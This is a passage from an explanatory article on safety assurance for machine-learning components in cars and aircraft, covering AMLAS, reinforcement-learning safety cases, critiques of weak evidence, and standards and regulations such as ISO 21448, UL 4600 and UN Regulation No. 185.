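Researchers have mostly applied these contracts to systems with well-understood equations. In 2019, Pierluigi Nuzzo, Jiwei Li and colleagues presented software that checks stochastic contracts for linear systems with random disturbances, and used it to design controllers for aircraft power networks. For learned perception, *CUBICS* comes closest to such a contract by making separate estimates for each situation, but it covers only one component at a time.

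### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and record their assumptions. The evidence can include a proof about the controller, test results for the detector and service records for the brakes. A contract can therefore be part of a safety case, but the case must also include reasons to believe the contract's assumption.

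*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a case study of this kind on an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes or cables. Its developers set out the argument in a diagram and supported it with simulations, monitoring during operation and formal verification of the neural networks that interpret the sonar images.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component (*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021). It has six stages, and engineers return to earlier ones when they find a problem.

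| Stage | Main result | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component | Find pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 m away |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the network | Position correct to within 5 pixels, in all the specified lighting |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and three data sets | Images in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights and under street lamps |
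| 4. Learning | Trained network and development log | Results on internal test images |
| 5. Verification | Evidence for each requirement | Results on separate verification images |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the component in the system | Log of errors found in the working car |

The method supplies a template for each stage's part of the argument. The main claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment, which is essentially a contract in words. Engineers must also explain how they turned a requirement about pedestrians into one about pixels and why their checks on that translation were sufficient, which ordinary contracts give them no place to do.

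The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate poor balance with a model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 percent of the training data came from men. The accuracy requirement also covers labels. In one study of eye images, the same model made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements over labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. For a pedestrian detector, engineers must also decide which point on a person's body counts as the person's position. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the point nearest the road.

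AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it doesn't set how safe the component has to be. It records the correctness of those requirements as an assumption, which another part of the safety case must support. One of its sample requirements is to identify the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If that meant missing 7 percent of pedestrians, the miss rate would be 7,000 times the limit in the braking example. Following the method carefully would not reveal that such a target was too low.

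### Controllers that learn by trial and error

AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions in a simulator or the real world and learns from rewards. Its behaviour determines what data it collects, so engineers have no finished data set to inspect.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see. The requirements for data apply to the simulator, which must reproduce the real vehicle's movements accurately and cover its whole operating environment. Safety requirements apply to sequences of actions, because a single steering command is rarely safe or unsafe by itself.

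They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
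| Verification, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Markov model built from 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements in the general tests but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the third stage and revise their plans. The case is a good argument for independent verification, because the developers' own results did not reveal the problem.

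### Weak evidence in a well-structured argument

Critics object that a clear structure can make weak evidence look convincing. The best-known example involves no machine learning. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered. About 40 percent of the hazards had been left "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, which turned the work into a paperwork exercise.

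The delivery vehicle is a small example of how this can happen even to careful researchers. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test results include only an average. That average, 15.5 steps, is possible even if a third of the missions spent 40 steps there and the rest about three. The success rates are too close to the target to confirm that the vehicle meets it. Even a success rate of 60.4 percent over 5,000 missions would establish, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is above about 59 percent. The fall to 57.6 percent near the obstacle is small enough to be chance.

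The published formulas for the first and third requirements also have their labels swapped. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60 percent of missions and reach the goal in at most 10 percent. The reported results show that this is a slip in the paper, not in the analysis. Still, an assessor who checked only that each requirement had a formula and a result would have missed all of these problems.

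A long argument can also be much weaker than it looks in a diagram of well-supported boxes. If a conclusion depends on 20 claims, and engineers are 95 percent sure of each, they should be only about 36 percent sure that all 20 are true, assuming the doubts are independent.

Defenders reply that the structure lets critics find such mistakes. Anyone can see that the 20-step limit doesn't match the reported average, whereas a bare statement that a vehicle is "99.9 percent safe" offers nothing to examine. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and focused on the real risks, rather than abandoned. Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed that engineers search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each.

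This reply is persuasive as long as an independent reviewer has the time and motive to look for mistakes. A safety case makes the reviewer's work easier but doesn't replace it.

### Requirements for each scenario

The National Academies committee's accuracy targets for each scenario are part of a development process that would give such an assessor more information. Engineers begin with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway. They then specify how much training data each learned component needs for each scenario and how that data should vary.

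Engineers can estimate how much training data a component needs by collecting some data, plotting accuracy against the number of training examples, and extending the curve. Suppose a detector misses 4 percent of pedestrians after training on 10,000 images and 2 percent after 40,000. If the pattern continues, halving the miss rate takes four times as many images, and reaching one miss in 100,000 would take about 160 billion. The engineers would then know early that they need a better sensor, a different design, or a backup that permits a looser target.

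During training, developers can give more weight to errors in the scenarios where mistakes do the most harm. A separate team then tests accuracy in each scenario, using its own data. The team also checks whether the network has learned misleading shortcuts, for example by changing the background of an image. Such a test could have exposed the classifier that relied on snow to recognise bears. The committee also suggests that several teams write the requirements independently, because close agreement between their versions would suggest that the requirements are valid.

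This process produces many small contracts instead of one, each with a testable target. For cases missing from the catalogue, the committee relies on retraining after deployment, which it calls an "outer loop". A resilience contract adds states in a similar way, but with retraining, engineers can test the new version before it reaches the road.

### What standards and regulators require

The main standards and rules for learned components in cars and aircraft require a process, a safety argument or both. None of them sets a failure rate that the component must meet, and they usually leave the numbers to the manufacturer.

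| Document | Status at the end of 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (cars) | Published in 2022 | A process, with numerical criteria that the manufacturer chooses |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in cars) | Published in 2024 | A process and an argument, with targets taken from elsewhere |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition published in 2023 | An argument |
| European guidance on machine learning in aviation | Guidance, not binding rules | A process called learning assurance |
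| ARP6983 / ED-324 (aviation) | Draft as of June 2026 | A process |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (automated driving) | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force | An argument, an audited process and monitoring in use |

The car standards give little guidance on deriving a component's requirements from those for the whole vehicle. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed and gained approval for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They report that ISO 21448 suggests translating a risk limit for the vehicle into performance requirements for its parts, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the translation is already done.

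BMW used probabilities to fill this gap. In one simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. From this, Werling and colleagues estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that at least two sensors fail together. Getting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

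The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If two sensors failed together in one encounter in 50,000, the estimate would nearly triple, and 1,000 encounters would be far too few to reveal such failures. The full framework includes a separate analysis of dependent failures. The framework is one of the few published examples of a manufacturer using component probabilities to support the approval of an automated car, although the conditions of use were narrow.

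UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. According to the National Academies committee, it requires developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning that cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and measures to reduce risk. The third edition added material on self-driving lorries.

Aviation is moving more slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on learning assurance, activities meant to find and correct errors in how developers collect data and train a network. EASA also commissioned a two-year research project to identify concrete ways for manufacturers to show compliance.

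SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the committee's draft machine-learning standard a "process standard". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, so controllers that learn by trial and error will probably have to wait longer for guidance.

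The United Nations rules could affect the most vehicles. A UN forum approved them in June 2026 with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to different treaties and approve cars in different ways. Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to a UN treaty notice (2026).

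Manufacturers must show that an automated car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules centred on the safety case instead of a single performance measure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

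Manufacturers have considerable freedom to choose their own standard of proof. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring the safety case to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to show that tests cover the operating domain reasonably well. Foretellix sells software for this purpose, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding. The quoted text requires manufacturers to have targets but doesn't set them. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would likewise let manufacturers decide how to apply the comparison with a careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better.

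This freedom makes the objection about weak evidence more serious, because a manufacturer could choose an easy target and then meet it. The main protection is that authorities must assess the evidence and manufacturers must keep reporting how their cars perform. Monitoring can expose a false claim that looked convincing on paper, but only after the cars are on the road. For example, Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company said it had fixed the problem.

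The UN rules also bar automated driving systems from relying on learning that changes the system in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A resilience contract that added new states while the car was driving would probably break this rule. The committee's outer loop could satisfy it, because developers retrain the system outside the car.

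A more basic difficulty is that some new cars may not have separate components for contracts to describe. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group examine whether such systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. Engineers could still write a contract for the whole car, or put a conventional guard around the model. But they could no longer require a detector to locate pedestrians within 2 m and then prove that the controller brakes in time, because the model may never output an estimate of the pedestrian's position.
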